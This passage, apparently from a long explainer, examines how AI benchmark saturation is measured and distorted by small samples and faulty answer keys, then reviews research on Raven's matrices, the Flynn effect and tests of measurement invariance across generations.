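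This choice can change the index a great deal. Suppose the top model scores 92.0 percent and the fifth 90.5 percent on 1,000 questions. With the square root, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points, R is 0.21 and the index is 0.96 (very high). With the full n, the standard error is 1.3 points, R is 1.19 and the index is 0.24 (low). The table shows the same effect on the five real benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues present as case studies. Its last column repeats their calculation with the full n.

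| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Index with √n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

There is some justification for the smaller number, because the textbook error covers only the chance involved in which questions are on the test. Scores also vary with prompt wording, model settings and grading, and adding questions does not remove that variation. But nothing suggests that the square root is the right allowance for it.

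The labels can also understate saturation. By the usual statistical standard, two scores differ reliably if R is at least 1.96, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. On MATH-500, the first and fifth models differ by five questions out of 500. With the full n, R is 1.4, so the benchmark cannot reliably separate them, even though its index of 0.14 counts as low saturation.

Since both models answer the same questions, a better comparison would count the questions that only one of them gets right. In the example with 920 and 905 right answers, there may be only 25 such questions, 20 that the first model gets right and 5 that the second does. That would be strong evidence that the first is better on questions of this kind. If there are 135 such questions, split 75 to 60, the same gap of 15 could easily be chance. Readers can't make this check when a leaderboard publishes only percentages.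 *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers in which 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied their index to 60 text-based benchmarks. They took most of these from reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and added others to cover missing types, such as multilingual tests. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties. Saturation was high for 15 of the 60 benchmarks and very high for another 14.

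The headline figure of nearly half depends on the square root. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the full n, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The rest moved down, because a larger m can only lower the index. Akhtar and colleagues say most changes across their checks were between neighbouring categories, but three of the five benchmarks in the table fall by two categories or more. The order of the benchmarks is much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. The index therefore ranks benchmarks by saturation reasonably well, but it is a poor basis for counting how many are saturated.

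Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Of those more than five years old, 55 percent had a high index, compared with 43 percent of those less than two years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers still treat age as one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation, because the association held in a regression that included the other properties. They attribute it to developers continuing to optimise for the same fixed target, which is plausible, but a comparison of benchmarks at a single point in time cannot confirm it.

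The other consistent predictor was size, with larger benchmarks less saturated. Part of this result comes from the formula itself, which gives scores of 92.0 and 90.5 percent an index of 0.99 on 100 questions but 0.64 on 100,000. Writing more questions is still good advice, as long as the new ones are hard enough to separate the best models.

The study's most surprising finding is that hiding the test questions seemed to make no difference to saturation, since secrecy should at least prevent contamination, the leak of test questions into training data. In their slides for the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) list the protective effect of private test sets among the myths that it refutes. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could hardly have detected a benefit. Even if secrecy halved the risk of saturation from 50 to 25 percent, two or more of the four private benchmarks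 would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and the public and private groups would look alike.

### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnant rather than saturated if its leading models are statistically indistinguishable but still score well below the maximum. The leaders may be stuck for now, and a new kind of model can spread the scores out again. Akhtar and Reuel cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as an example.

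The formula does not separate the two cases because it contains only the gap between the models and no ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, yet its top models had solved only about 79 percent of the questions. Some of the 29 benchmarks with a high index may therefore be stagnant and still have hard questions left. Ulurmak and Kurban add that the result depends on which models are compared and how they were tested, and that a high index does not make a benchmark invalid.

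A cluster of models at 79 percent can also mean that the other 21 percent of the questions have no right answer.

### Ceilings below 100 percent

If a fraction e of a test's answer keys is wrong, a model that always gives the correct answer scores 1 − e. For ArabicMMLU, a benchmark of school and university questions in Arabic, *Jais 3* (2026) gives a practical ceiling of about 96 percent. It also cites an estimate that 6.49 percent of the questions in the English-language MMLU contain errors. Differences between models that score above 90 percent on a test with errors like these are hard to interpret.

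Hard questions are more difficult to write and check, so the newest benchmarks can have the lowest ceilings. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues asked physicists to audit six physics benchmarks. One was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions by experts in many fields. The physicists checked 98 of the 202 text-only physics questions, the ones on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. The model was at fault in eight cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in four, and the question or answer key was defective in the other 86.

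At least 43 percent of the questions were therefore unusable, and a physicist who made no mistakes could have expected to score about 57 percent. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 47.3 percent on the original set and 78.7 percent on the 116 questions that remained. It solved about 96 questions before the audit and 91 after it, so the higher percentage comes entirely from the smaller number of questions. The true share of unusable questions may be higher, since the physicists did not check questions that the model had passed. Choosing which questions to check based on one model's failures could also inflate that model's score relative to its rivals.

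Errors can change the order of the models too. On PHYBench, another of the six, an automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key wrote the same quantity as √6P/18. At first, GPT-5.6-Sol came last of three models with 26.5 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 46.5. After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol led narrowly with 90.2 percent, and the three models were within three points of each other. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), on tests of choosing a word's meaning in context, also argues that when the leading systems are within a point of one another, a few percent of wrong labels start to determine their order.

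Broken tasks can raise a score as well as lower it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 public programming tasks that the company had earlier recommended to other developers. It estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. If every broken task were impossible, no model could score much above 70 percent, but the best pass rate had already reached 80.3 percent. Some tasks have tests so strict that they reject working solutions, which lowers scores, while others have tests so loose that incomplete solutions pass, which raises them. Nobody can therefore correct a published result just by subtracting the error rate. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

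Item response theory offers a cheaper way to find bad questions than having experts read them all. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used the pattern of models' answers to flag suspicious questions. Of the flagged questions, 81 percent were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3 percent of the rest. One leading reward model, a model that scores other models' answers, agreed with the wrong labels 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for its peers. A model that has memorised the answer key can score above the ceiling that such errors should impose, so a score above that ceiling is a warning sign.

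### When the ceiling means mastery

Sometimes scores reach the top of the scale because the test-takers have mastered the task, as when a class learns every word on its spelling list. Akhtar and colleagues accept this explanation for benchmarks that measure a clearly defined ability, and call saturation neutral in itself. The explanation holds only if the questions represent the whole task, the answer keys are right, and the models do about as well on new questions of the same kind.

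GPT-5.6-Sol solves nearly 90 percent of the questions on five of the six corrected physics benchmarks, and with four attempts it solves more than 90 percent on all six. This is good evidence that it has nearly mastered well-posed physics problems with a definite answer, but not that it has mastered physics research. Ansari and colleagues also set GPT-based agents to work on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any of them.

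Even on a mastered task, the last percentage point can matter more than the ten before it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a chain of 100 independent steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. A model that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time succeeds 90 percent of the time. On a benchmark of 500 questions, the first would make about five errors and the second about one, and chance could easily produce or erase that difference. Telling them apart reliably takes roughly a thousand questions and an answer key with an error rate well below 1 percent.

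## What Raven's matrices measure and why scores on them rose so much

Raven's matrices need no reading, arithmetic or general knowledge, so psychologists long regarded them as a test of little besides reasoning. Scores nevertheless rose so much that the standard version ran short of hard puzzles. If any rise in test scores showed that people had become more intelligent, this one should have. Whether it did depends on how people solve the puzzles.

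### Solving a matrix

A matrix puzzle is a grid of figures, usually three by three, with the bottom right cell empty. The test-taker picks the missing figure from a set of options, often eight. The table describes in words a puzzle adapted from an example in *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990), the best-known analysis of how people solve these puzzles.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
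|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Diamond, dark vertical lines | Square, striped vertical lines | Triangle, clear vertical lines |
| Row 2 | Square, clear horizontal lines | Triangle, dark horizontal lines | Diamond, striped horizontal lines |
| Row 3 | Triangle, striped slanting lines | Diamond, clear slanting lines | ? |

Each complete row has one diamond, one square and one triangle, and the third row lacks a square. Each complete row also has one set of dark lines, one striped and one clear, and the third row lacks the dark ones. The lines keep the same direction within a row, and those in the third row slant, so the answer is a square with dark slanting lines. Some wrong options fit only part of the pattern. A square with clear slanting lines, for example, would tempt someone who overlooked the shading.

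This is one of the easier puzzles. Carpenter and her colleagues studied the harder Advanced version of the test and found that five kinds of rule covered nearly all of its puzzles.

| Rule | What happens along a row |
|---|---|
| Constant in a row | A feature stays the same, though it may change from one row to the next |
| Quantitative pairwise progression | A feature grows or shrinks in steps, such as one, two and three squares |
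| Figure addition or subtraction | Two cells combine to make the third, or one is taken away from another |
| Distribution of three values | Three versions of a feature appear once each |
| Distribution of two values | An element appears in two cells and is missing from the third |

The puzzle above uses the distribution of three values twice, for shape and shading, and a constant for the direction of the lines. People find the distribution of two values especially hard, partly because they have to treat a missing element as part of the pattern.

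### What makes a matrix hard

Carpenter and colleagues asked 12 students to think aloud while they solved 34 puzzles, and tracked their eye movements. All the students worked in small steps, comparing pairs of cells until they settled on one rule, then going back over the grid to look for the next. On puzzles with two rules, they named the first after about ten seconds and the second about ten seconds later. Harder puzzles needed more steps, but the individual comparisons between two cells did not get longer. As the number of rules rose from one to two to three, the average number of times students scanned a whole row or column rose from 7 to 11 to 25.

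The number of rules in a puzzle, not counting constants, accounted for 57 percent of the variation in error rates between puzzles. Students gave wrong answers to 16 percent of the puzzles with one rule and 59 percent of those with three or four. The kind of rule also mattered, with an error rate of 6 percent for a single progression and 29 percent for a single distribution of three values. Some puzzles had misleading cues about which elements belonged together. In 74 percent of the errors on these, the students' comments showed that they had matched the wrong elements or could not find a match.

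The researchers concluded that people differ mainly in their ability to find abstract rules and to keep track of several goals at once. To test the second ability, they gave 45 students both the matrices and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The students learned a strategy for the puzzle beforehand, so they had little left to discover, but the strategy involves many nested subgoals. Errors on the two tasks correlated at 0.77. The need to keep track of goals in both tasks plausibly explains the correlation, though the researchers acknowledge that applying the strategy also takes some abstraction.

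They also wrote two computer programs that solved the puzzles from hand-written descriptions. The simpler program solved 23 of the 34, the same as the median student. The better one, which could also handle missing elements, manage its goals and back out of a wrong guess, solved 32. When the researchers deleted one rule from its list, the distribution of two values, it solved only 23. That loss of nine puzzles was almost as large as the loss of 11 when they severely limited its memory, so that anything beyond three rules displaced its goals.

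The programmers gave both programs a list of rules, so the programs only had to recognise which rules applied, not discover them. Carpenter and her colleagues argue that this matters little for most of the rules, since every student could describe them on at least some puzzles. They make an exception for the distribution of two values, which some students seemed not to know.

### Is it a pure test of general ability?

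Charles Spearman thought that general ability consisted largely of working out relations between things, and his student John Raven designed the matrices to test this ability. Arthur Jensen, an American psychologist and later the most prominent defender of Spearman's theory, regarded the test as a nearly pure measure of the general factor, g. On this view, a person's score depends almost entirely on g and random error.

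The main evidence that Raven's matrices measure general intelligence, or g, is that scores on them correlate with scores on so many other tests. In the 1980s, Richard Snow and his colleagues mapped ability tests, placing two tests closer together the more strongly their scores correlated. Simple verbal, numerical and spatial tests formed separate clusters near the edge, and Raven's matrices were in the middle. *Error patterns on the Ravens Standard Progressive Matrices test* (Kunda, 2016) explains that such correlations led psychologists to consider the matrices one of the best measures of g among tests that use a single type of question.

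But a test can be at the centre of such a map without being a pure measure of g. In 2015 the psychologist Gilles Gignac set out three conditions for purity: the test must have a very high loading on g, share nothing with a narrower group of tests beyond what g explains, and have almost no reliable variation of its own. He checked these conditions in three large samples with a bifactor model, which splits the variation in each test into a general part, a part it shares with similar tests and a part unique to it.

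| Source of variation in Raven's scores | Approximate share | Implied loading |
|---|---|---|
| General factor | 50% | 0.71 |
| Fluid reasoning, apart from g | 10% | 0.32 |
| Specific to the matrices | 25% | 0.50 |
| Random error | 15% | |

Each loading is the square root of the corresponding share of variance. A loading of about 0.7 on g is good, but several ordinary subtests match it. The specific part is more of a problem for Jensen's view. If people improved by one standard deviation in whatever is specific to matrices, their scores would rise by half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points, with no change in g.

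The split depends on which other tests are in the battery. With more tests of abstract reasoning, some of the 25 percent would probably move to the fluid reasoning factor, but that would not make the test a purer measure of g. Researchers also disagree about whether the puzzles all measure the same ability. Verguts (2000) cites one factor analysis of the Advanced version that found one factor and another that found two.

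Matrices tests also vary in precision. In *Large-Scale Item-Level Analysis of the Figural Matrices Test*, Helland-Riise, Norrøne and Andersson (2024) examined a 36-question test that the Norwegian armed forces modelled on Raven's, using individual answers from 113,671 young people from 2011 to 2017. Practically everyone solved the ten easiest questions, so these were useless for the analysis. On the other 26, a model that assumes a single ability fitted the answers well, but the test was precise only for low scorers.

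The study reports the test's information at each level of ability, which can be converted into a standard error in IQ points. The error was about 7 points for people more than two standard deviations below average, where the test is most precise. It was 9 to 10 points at the average and 10 to 12 a little above it. The 95 percent margin of error for an average person's score was therefore almost 20 points in either direction. The armed forces originally designed the test to screen out low scorers, so its greater precision at the low end is partly deliberate. But researchers have also used it to study people of high ability, and Helland-Riise and colleagues advise caution about those results. These errors largely average out when researchers compare large groups, but the effect of having too few hard questions does not.

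### Large gains on a "culture-free" test

Because the matrices contain no words or facts, many psychologists called them culture-free, or at least less dependent on culture than other tests. Scores on tests of reasoning rose about twice as fast as scores on tests of knowledge. If better schooling and more books had caused the rise, the gains should have been largest in vocabulary and general knowledge.

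The clearest figures come from countries that gave the same test for decades, because changes in norms or questions don't complicate the comparison. In 1987 Flynn published results from the Dutch army, which tested nearly all young men on 40 of Raven's puzzles.

| Year | Dutch recruits with more than 24 right answers |
|---|---|
| 1952 | 31.2% |
| 1962 | 46.4% |
| 1972 | 63.2% |
| 1981–82 | 82.2% |

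If scores follow a bell curve, a score of 24 was 0.49 standard deviations above the average in 1952 and 0.92 below it thirty years later. The average therefore rose by 1.41 standard deviations, or 21 IQ points, which is 7 points a decade. Belgian recruits gained about 7 points on the matrices in the nine years after 1958. Norway has also kept its test largely unchanged since the 1950s, although gains there later stalled.

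Flynn thought it absurd to read such gains as gains in intelligence. By 1952 norms, about a quarter of young Dutchmen in 1982 would have had an IQ of 130 or more, compared with 2 percent in 1952. He saw no sign of the cultural flowering that so many gifted people should have produced. He concluded at the time that the tests measured a kind of abstract problem-solving only weakly linked to intelligence.

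### Flynn's account: the habit of abstraction

Flynn later explained the change by arguing that longer schooling and less manual work had given people the habit of sorting things into abstract categories and reasoning about hypothetical cases. His favourite example was the question of what a dog and a rabbit have in common. Someone in 1900 might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while the answer that earns full marks today is that both are mammals. People in 1900 knew what dogs and rabbits were, but they were more interested in how the animals were used than in how they were classified.

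A second example is the question of how dusk and dawn are alike. A child might first think of the half-lit sky, notice that this is not the deepest similarity, and then say that both separate day from night. Fox and Mitchum (2013) discuss this example in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on “Culture-Free” Tests*. They report that the average child had come to score at the 94th percentile of the grandparents' generation on the Wechsler subtest Similarities.

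Flynn's account fits the pattern of gains across subtests, which were large on Similarities and small on vocabulary, arithmetic and general knowledge. The WAIS-5 results are similar. But Flynn already knew much of this pattern when he developed the account, so the fit is weak confirmation. His argument also has a gap, since it is not obvious why someone who classifies dogs as mammals should be better at seeing how lines and circles combine. A more specific theory would predict which matrix puzzles should have become easier.

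### Fox and Mitchum's account: matching things that look different

Mark Fox and Ainsley Mitchum developed such a theory. In an easy matrix, the elements that correspond to each other look alike and are in the same position. In a hard one they may share neither, and have only a role in common. A version of one of their examples with letters is:

PQR is to RPQ as SPS is to QQ_

The answer is P, because every letter in the first half of the analogy occurs twice, and P is the only letter in the second half without a match. Nothing about the letter P suggests that it is one of a pair, so the solver has to stop looking at the letters themselves and search for a role they could all fill. The rule is the distribution of two values again. Fox and Mitchum point out that it is as familiar as the one people use to sort socks, so the difficulty is in thinking of it here.

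They sorted the rules in the Advanced matrices into three levels. At level 1, corresponding elements share both appearance and position. At level 2 they share only one of these, and at level 3 they share neither. If later generations are better at matching dissimilar things, they should have gained most on the puzzles with level 3 rules, and the number of rules in a puzzle should not affect the size of the gain.

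To test this, they compared the success rates for each of the 36 puzzles in two groups of young adults. One group was 2,256 people in Britain born around 1940, and the other was 1,611 students born around 1990, drawn from five studies in several countries. The two groups solved about the same share of the puzzles overall, 60 and 63 percent, but did well on different ones.

| | Correlation with success rate, born c. 1940 | Correlation with success rate, born c. 1990 | Correlation with gain between the groups |
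|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilarity of matching elements | −0.61 | −0.50 | 0.60 |
| Number of rules | −0.59 | −0.61 | −0.10 |

Each figure in the table is adjusted for the other property. Both properties made a puzzle harder within each generation, but only dissimilarity was related to the gain between generations. Differences between people of the same generation may therefore have different causes from differences between generations. Keeping several rules in mind clearly matters for who does well in a given year, but it does not seem to explain why scores rose.

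The comparison has weaknesses. The correlation of 0.60 comes from only 36 puzzles, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.78. Most of the earlier group were air force recruits, while the later group were students, mainly of psychology. The earlier group must also have been unusually able for its time, because it matched people born fifty years later. But when the researchers compared each of the five later samples separately with the earlier group, the relation with dissimilarity was positive every time.

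A follow-up in the same paper was less conclusive. Fox and Mitchum compared 72 people whose average age was 73 with 151 people whose average age was 19, and looked at their wrong answers as well as their right ones. Among people with equal scores, the older ones had found more rules, as the theory implies they would if they lost points mainly on abstract matching. But the direct measure of abstract matching showed no such difference, perhaps because the test has too few suitable wrong options. Age could also have affected the results.

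### Letter series and two generations of the same age

Fox and Mitchum (2014), in *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores*, dealt with the problem of age by using data from Long Beach, California. They compared 511 people born between 1899 and 1920 with 723 people born between 1921 and 1940, about 20 years later on average. Everyone was between 58 and 79 when tested, and the two groups' average ages were within a year of each other.

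The tests asked people to continue a series of letters, or of months and days. One series that requires only the lower level of abstraction is:

m q n q o q p q q q _

The letter q keeps returning, and the letters between follow the alphabet, so the answer is r. It is enough to know the order of the letters. At the higher level, people have to see the letters as parts of a group:

a b b a c d d c e f f _

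The series is made up of groups of four letters. In each group, the second letter repeats and then the first returns, so the answer is e. The letters a, c and e do not look alike, and they correspond only because each comes first in its group.

Besides the two levels, the researchers took account of constants such as the q in the first series, because a constant helps people see where each group begins. In their model, each person has an overall ability, which counts equally on all questions, and an abstraction score, which counts more on the abstract ones. The abstraction score has a weight of 0 for lower-level series with a constant, 2 for higher-level series without one, and 1 for the rest. If the tests measured both generations in the same way, people with equal overall ability should have had the same average abstraction score in each.

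The later generation scored about 6 IQ points higher overall, and it also had higher abstraction scores at any given level of overall ability. Chance is very unlikely to explain this (t = 6.37). Measurement invariance had therefore failed in the direction the theory predicted, on a new type of test and between generations only 20 years apart.

This is the best evidence for the theory, because Fox and Mitchum made the prediction before they looked at these data. But they did not estimate how much of the 6-point gain came from abstraction. People also tend to have to keep more in mind to solve abstract series, so the letter tests don't separate the two explanations as well as the matrices did. And because the groups were the same age, the later generation took the tests in 1994 or 2000, while the earlier group included people tested in 1978. If people in their sixties and seventies were healthier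 in the 1990s, for example, that could have contributed to the difference.

### Familiarity with tests, and guessing

A simpler explanation is that people got used to tests. A Dutch recruit in 1982 had probably taken more multiple-choice tests at school than one in 1952, and may have been more willing to guess when he was stuck. Some evidence of such a change comes from Estonia, where Olev and Aasa Must compared schoolchildren of the 1930s with those of 2006 on the same set of tests, which did not include Raven's matrices. The later children left fewer questions blank and gave more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

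Blind guessing adds far too few right answers to explain the gains on matrices, though. Each question has eight options, so a person gains an average of one right answer for every eight guesses. Among the young adults in Fox and Mitchum's follow-up, who took a 32-question version of the test, the standard deviation was about five right answers. A gain the size of the Dutch one would be about seven more right answers, which would take 56 guesses, more than the test has questions. Educated guesses succeed more often, but a person who can rule out half the options has already understood part of the pattern. Guessing also doesn't explain why the gains are larger on puzzles with dissimilar elements than on equally difficult ones with many rules.

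Familiarity with tests in general is harder to rule out as a cause. Flynn argued that taking similar tests repeatedly raises scores by only five or six IQ points, far less than the Dutch gain. But that figure is for people who aren't told how the tests work, and people who learn the rules gain much more.

### What happens when people learn the rules

In *Teaching the underlying rules of figural matrices in a short video*, Schneider, Becker and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 112 psychology students to watch either a video of less than 14 minutes that explained rules behind matrix puzzles or an irrelevant video of similar length. Both groups then solved matrices. In this experiment and a repeat with 229 trainee teachers, the group taught the rules scored at least 1.19 standard deviations higher than the other group.

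That difference would be about 18 points on an IQ scale, nearly as much as Dutch recruits gained in thirty years. The average student who had watched the fifteen-minute video did better than 88 percent of those who had not. Schneider (2022) notes in *Increasing Intelligence Test Scores* that psychologists do not regard such gains as gains in ability.

The experiment shows that knowing a few rules can raise scores by as much as the Dutch gains. It does not prove that the Dutch gains came about in the same way, since the army did not show its recruits a video. But it makes Fox and Mitchum's theory more plausible, because they also attribute the rise to a kind of knowledge. They argue that later generations had learned, without any lessons on matrices, that elements which look different may still correspond.

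People can also learn a better method from practice alone. In a study published in 2015, Taylor Hayes and his colleagues tracked the eye movements of 35 people who took Raven's Advanced matrices twice. Scores rose the second time, and changes in how people moved their eyes over the puzzles accounted for about a third of the variation in their gains. After the researchers allowed for these changes in strategy, the remaining gain was no longer statistically significant. With only 35 people, they could have missed a modest gain in reasoning, but they found no evidence of one.

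### Does the score still measure the discovery of rules?

Psychologists usually class matrices as tests of induction. *The Hagen Matrices Test (HMT)*, which describes one such test, cites a definition of induction as the ability to observe something and discover the rules behind it. A person who has just learned the rules from a video does not have to discover them, so the test no longer seems to measure induction in that person.

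The matrices still ranked students who had learned the rules from the video about as well as those who had not. All the students in Schneider and colleagues' experiments had taken another intelligence test beforehand, and its correlation with the matrices was much the same for both groups, at about 0.55 in the first experiment and 0.40 in the second.

The two groups may have used different abilities even though the correlations were equal. Someone who knows the rules still has to work out which ones apply, match up the elements and keep track of several rules at once, much as Carpenter's programs did. These skills also correlate with general intelligence. Patrick Loesche, Jennifer Wiley and Marcus Hasselhorn (2015) gave some people the rules of Raven's Advanced matrices and found that their scores still depended strongly on working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information in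 mind. In two of the experiments, the relation was stronger than among people who did not have the rules. Eye tracking suggested that people who knew the rules were more likely to construct the answer before looking at the options.

So after instruction the score depends less on finding rules and more on applying them. Scores remain largely comparable if everyone has had the same instruction, but when only some people have had it, two people with the same score may differ considerably in ability. Consistent with this, Schneider found that the matrices correlated less with the other intelligence test when he combined the taught and untaught students than within either group.

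Comparing generations is like combining those two groups. Raven's matrices could correctly rank the recruits within each year, 1952 and 1982, even if the 21-point gap between the years partly reflected rules and strategies that the later recruits did not have to work out for themselves. The same problem arises when an AI model trained on thousands of matrix puzzles gets the same score as a person who has never seen one.

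## Did general intelligence rise? Tests of measurement invariance

Scores on matrices alone cannot show whether people reason better or only know what to look for. A battery of different tests provides more evidence, because if general ability rose, the gain on each test should be proportional to that test's loading on the general factor. Psychologists check this by testing for measurement invariance between generations.

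### The procedure

Researchers need scores on the same subtests from two generations. They start with a one-factor model and then require more and more of its parameters to be equal in both.

| Step | What has to be equal | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The pattern of which subtests depend on which factor | The battery measures different abilities in the two generations |
| Metric | The loadings | A subtest depends more on the factor in one generation |
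| Scalar | The intercepts | People of equal ability get different average scores on a subtest |
| Strict | The error variances | Luck and test-specific skill matter more in one generation |

At each step, researchers use software to find the values that best fit both generations under the new restriction, then check how much worse the fit has become. They often measure fit with the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model that treats the subtests as unrelated. By a widely used rule, a restriction fails if it lowers the CFI by more than 0.01. A significance test would be too strict for large samples, because with many thousands of people even a trivial mismatch is statistically significant.

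If a subtest's loading differs between generations, the size of the gain depends on ability. Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.6 in the older generation and 0.8 in the younger one, with the same intercept. People of average ability then get the same score in both generations. Among people one standard deviation above average, the younger generation scores 0.2 higher, and among people one standard deviation below, it scores 0.2 lower.

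The intercepts matter most for the Flynn effect. Suppose three subtests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in both generations, and ability rises by 0.5 standard deviations.

| Subtest | Loading | Predicted gain | Observed gain | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The program has to estimate the rise in ability, which was actually 0.5, from the test scores. When the intercepts must be equal across the generations, one change in the factor has to account for all three observed gains. A least-squares calculation puts that change at 0.74, which predicts gains of 0.59, 0.52 and 0.44. These are too high for A and B and far too low for C, so the fit gets worse and scalar invariance fails. If the researchers then let the intercept of C differ between the generations, the program estimates a rise of 0.5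 in the factor and a separate gain of 0.60 on C.

Choosing which intercept to free takes some judgement. The same gains would result if ability had risen by 1.5 and something else had lowered scores on A by 0.80 and on B by 0.70. Researchers prefer the first account because it requires one exception instead of two, but that argument weakens as the number of exceptions grows. The procedure also counts anything that raises all the scores in proportion to their loadings as a rise in ability, even if it is something else. Invariance is therefore necessary for interpreting a gain in scores as a gain in ability, for AI models as much as for people, but it doesn't prove that ability rose.

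### Dutch, Estonian, Danish and Norwegian scores

Wicherts and colleagues applied the procedure to five data sets. Three were Dutch: the Wechsler adult test from 1967 to 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 to 1995, and a children's intelligence test from 1982 to 1993. The other two were published results from Estonia and Denmark, which they reanalysed. They concluded that invariance between generations did not hold.

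Some of the subtests showed uniform bias, meaning that at every level of ability, one generation scored higher than its ability implied, and by the same amount. The extra 0.60 on subtest C is an example. The gains therefore could not have come only from the abilities the tests were supposed to measure. General ability may also have risen, since the unbiased subtests may have gained too. But the difference in total scores combines any such rise with gains specific to particular subtests, so it can't be used to measure either.

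Norway has an even better record. Its armed forces' test, unchanged since 1954, has sections on figure matrices, word similarities and mathematics. The total score rose until 1993 and then declined. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) shows that figure matrices drove most of the rise, while word similarities and mathematics drove the decline. According to its analysis, neither the rise nor the decline reflects a change in the general factor.

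*Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, test vendor RiotIQ's summary of the study, adds that mathematics scores are now lower than in 1957. It reports that the researchers blame the fall in word scores on vocabulary becoming outdated, and the fall in mathematics scores on schools teaching less calculation by hand.

With only three sections, though, the general factor is hard to identify. Scores on matrices stayed about level after 1993 while the other two fell. The same pattern would appear if general ability had declined but a further gain specific to matrices had hidden the decline in that section. The explanations based on old words and hand calculation make this less likely, because each would affect only one section. But these explanations are plausible guesses that the scores do not test.

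### Twins in Louisville

Giangrande and colleagues had data on 11 subtests of the Wechsler children's test, taken by 1,187 twins in and around Louisville, Kentucky, between 1957 and 1999. Most of the twins took the test more than once between the ages of 7 and 15. Because the study used three editions over four decades, the researchers could look for the Flynn effect in two ways. Children born later should score higher on the same edition, and scores should drop when a new edition with fresh norms is introduced.

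They used a model that can be written for each subtest as

score = loading × general factor + a × birth date + r × edition + error

Birth date and edition also affect the general factor. If a and r are both zero, performance on the subtest has improved exactly as much as its loading implies. If a is positive, it has improved more. The sign of r is reversed because new norms lower scores. A negative r means that scores on the subtest dropped more than expected with a new edition, so people had been improving on it faster than expected.

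The general factor rose by 3.1 IQ points a decade, and it dropped by 10.8 points over the two changes of edition. Both results look like the ordinary Flynn effect. But on 8 of the 11 subtests, the gain was not proportional to the subtest's loading on the general factor. The table gives the results for birth date, converted to IQ points a decade. The third column comes from a separate model for each subtest, and the fourth gives the value of *a* in the equation.

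| Subtest | Task | Gain per decade | Difference from the gain its loading implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | General knowledge | 2.0 | −1.9 |
| Comprehension | Questions about everyday situations | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Arithmetic | Mental arithmetic | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| Similarities | What two things have in common | 3.6 | −1.1 |
| Vocabulary | Meanings of words | 1.1 | −3.3 |
| Digit Span | Repeating digits | 1.4 | 0.6 |
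| Picture Completion | Finding what is missing from a picture | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Picture Arrangement | Putting pictures in order to tell a story | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Block Design | Copying patterns with blocks | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Object Assembly | Jigsaw puzzles | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Coding | Matching symbols to numbers at speed | 5.2 | 3.3 |

Six of the differences in the last column are statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons: those for Information, Similarities, Vocabulary and three of the picture and speed tasks (Picture Completion, Picture Arrangement and Coding). The other two of the eight subtests, Digit Span and Block Design, are included because their scores departed from what their loadings predicted when the edition changed. The changes of edition also confirm the contrast between Vocabulary and Picture Arrangement. With each new edition, Picture Arrangement scores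 dropped by about 5 points more than expected, and Vocabulary scores by about 5.5 points less.

Giangrande and colleagues call the departures modest, which is fair for most of the subtests, but the largest are about the size of the gain on the general factor. The broader scores also don't fully fit the usual account, in which reasoning improves faster than knowledge. Across birth dates, verbal IQ rose by 3.1 points a decade and performance IQ, which covers the picture, puzzle and speed tasks, by 2.9. Performance IQ rose faster only in the comparison between editions, and not at every age. The researchers have no clear explanation for the discrepancy.

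The model also fits the data poorly. Its CFI is about 0.62, well below the conventional minimum of 0.95. A second index, based on the typical gap between the observed correlations and those the model predicts, is about 0.12, above the usual limit of 0.08. A third is 0.065, just over its limit of 0.06. Giangrande and colleagues note that these limits are only rough guides for a model this complicated. They also suspect that one factor is too few, since the Wechsler subtests are known to form verbal and performance groups. If so, some of the seemingly separate gains on performance subtests may be a single gain in a broader performance ability.

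The results for Picture Completion are a reason for caution about the details. When the subtest was analysed on its own, scores did not rise with birth date, but in the full model they rose 1.2 points a decade more than the subtest's loading implies. Together, these results would mean that the rise in general ability had made children worse at finding what is missing from a picture. The models handle the data differently, so their results need not match exactly, but this mismatch is large.

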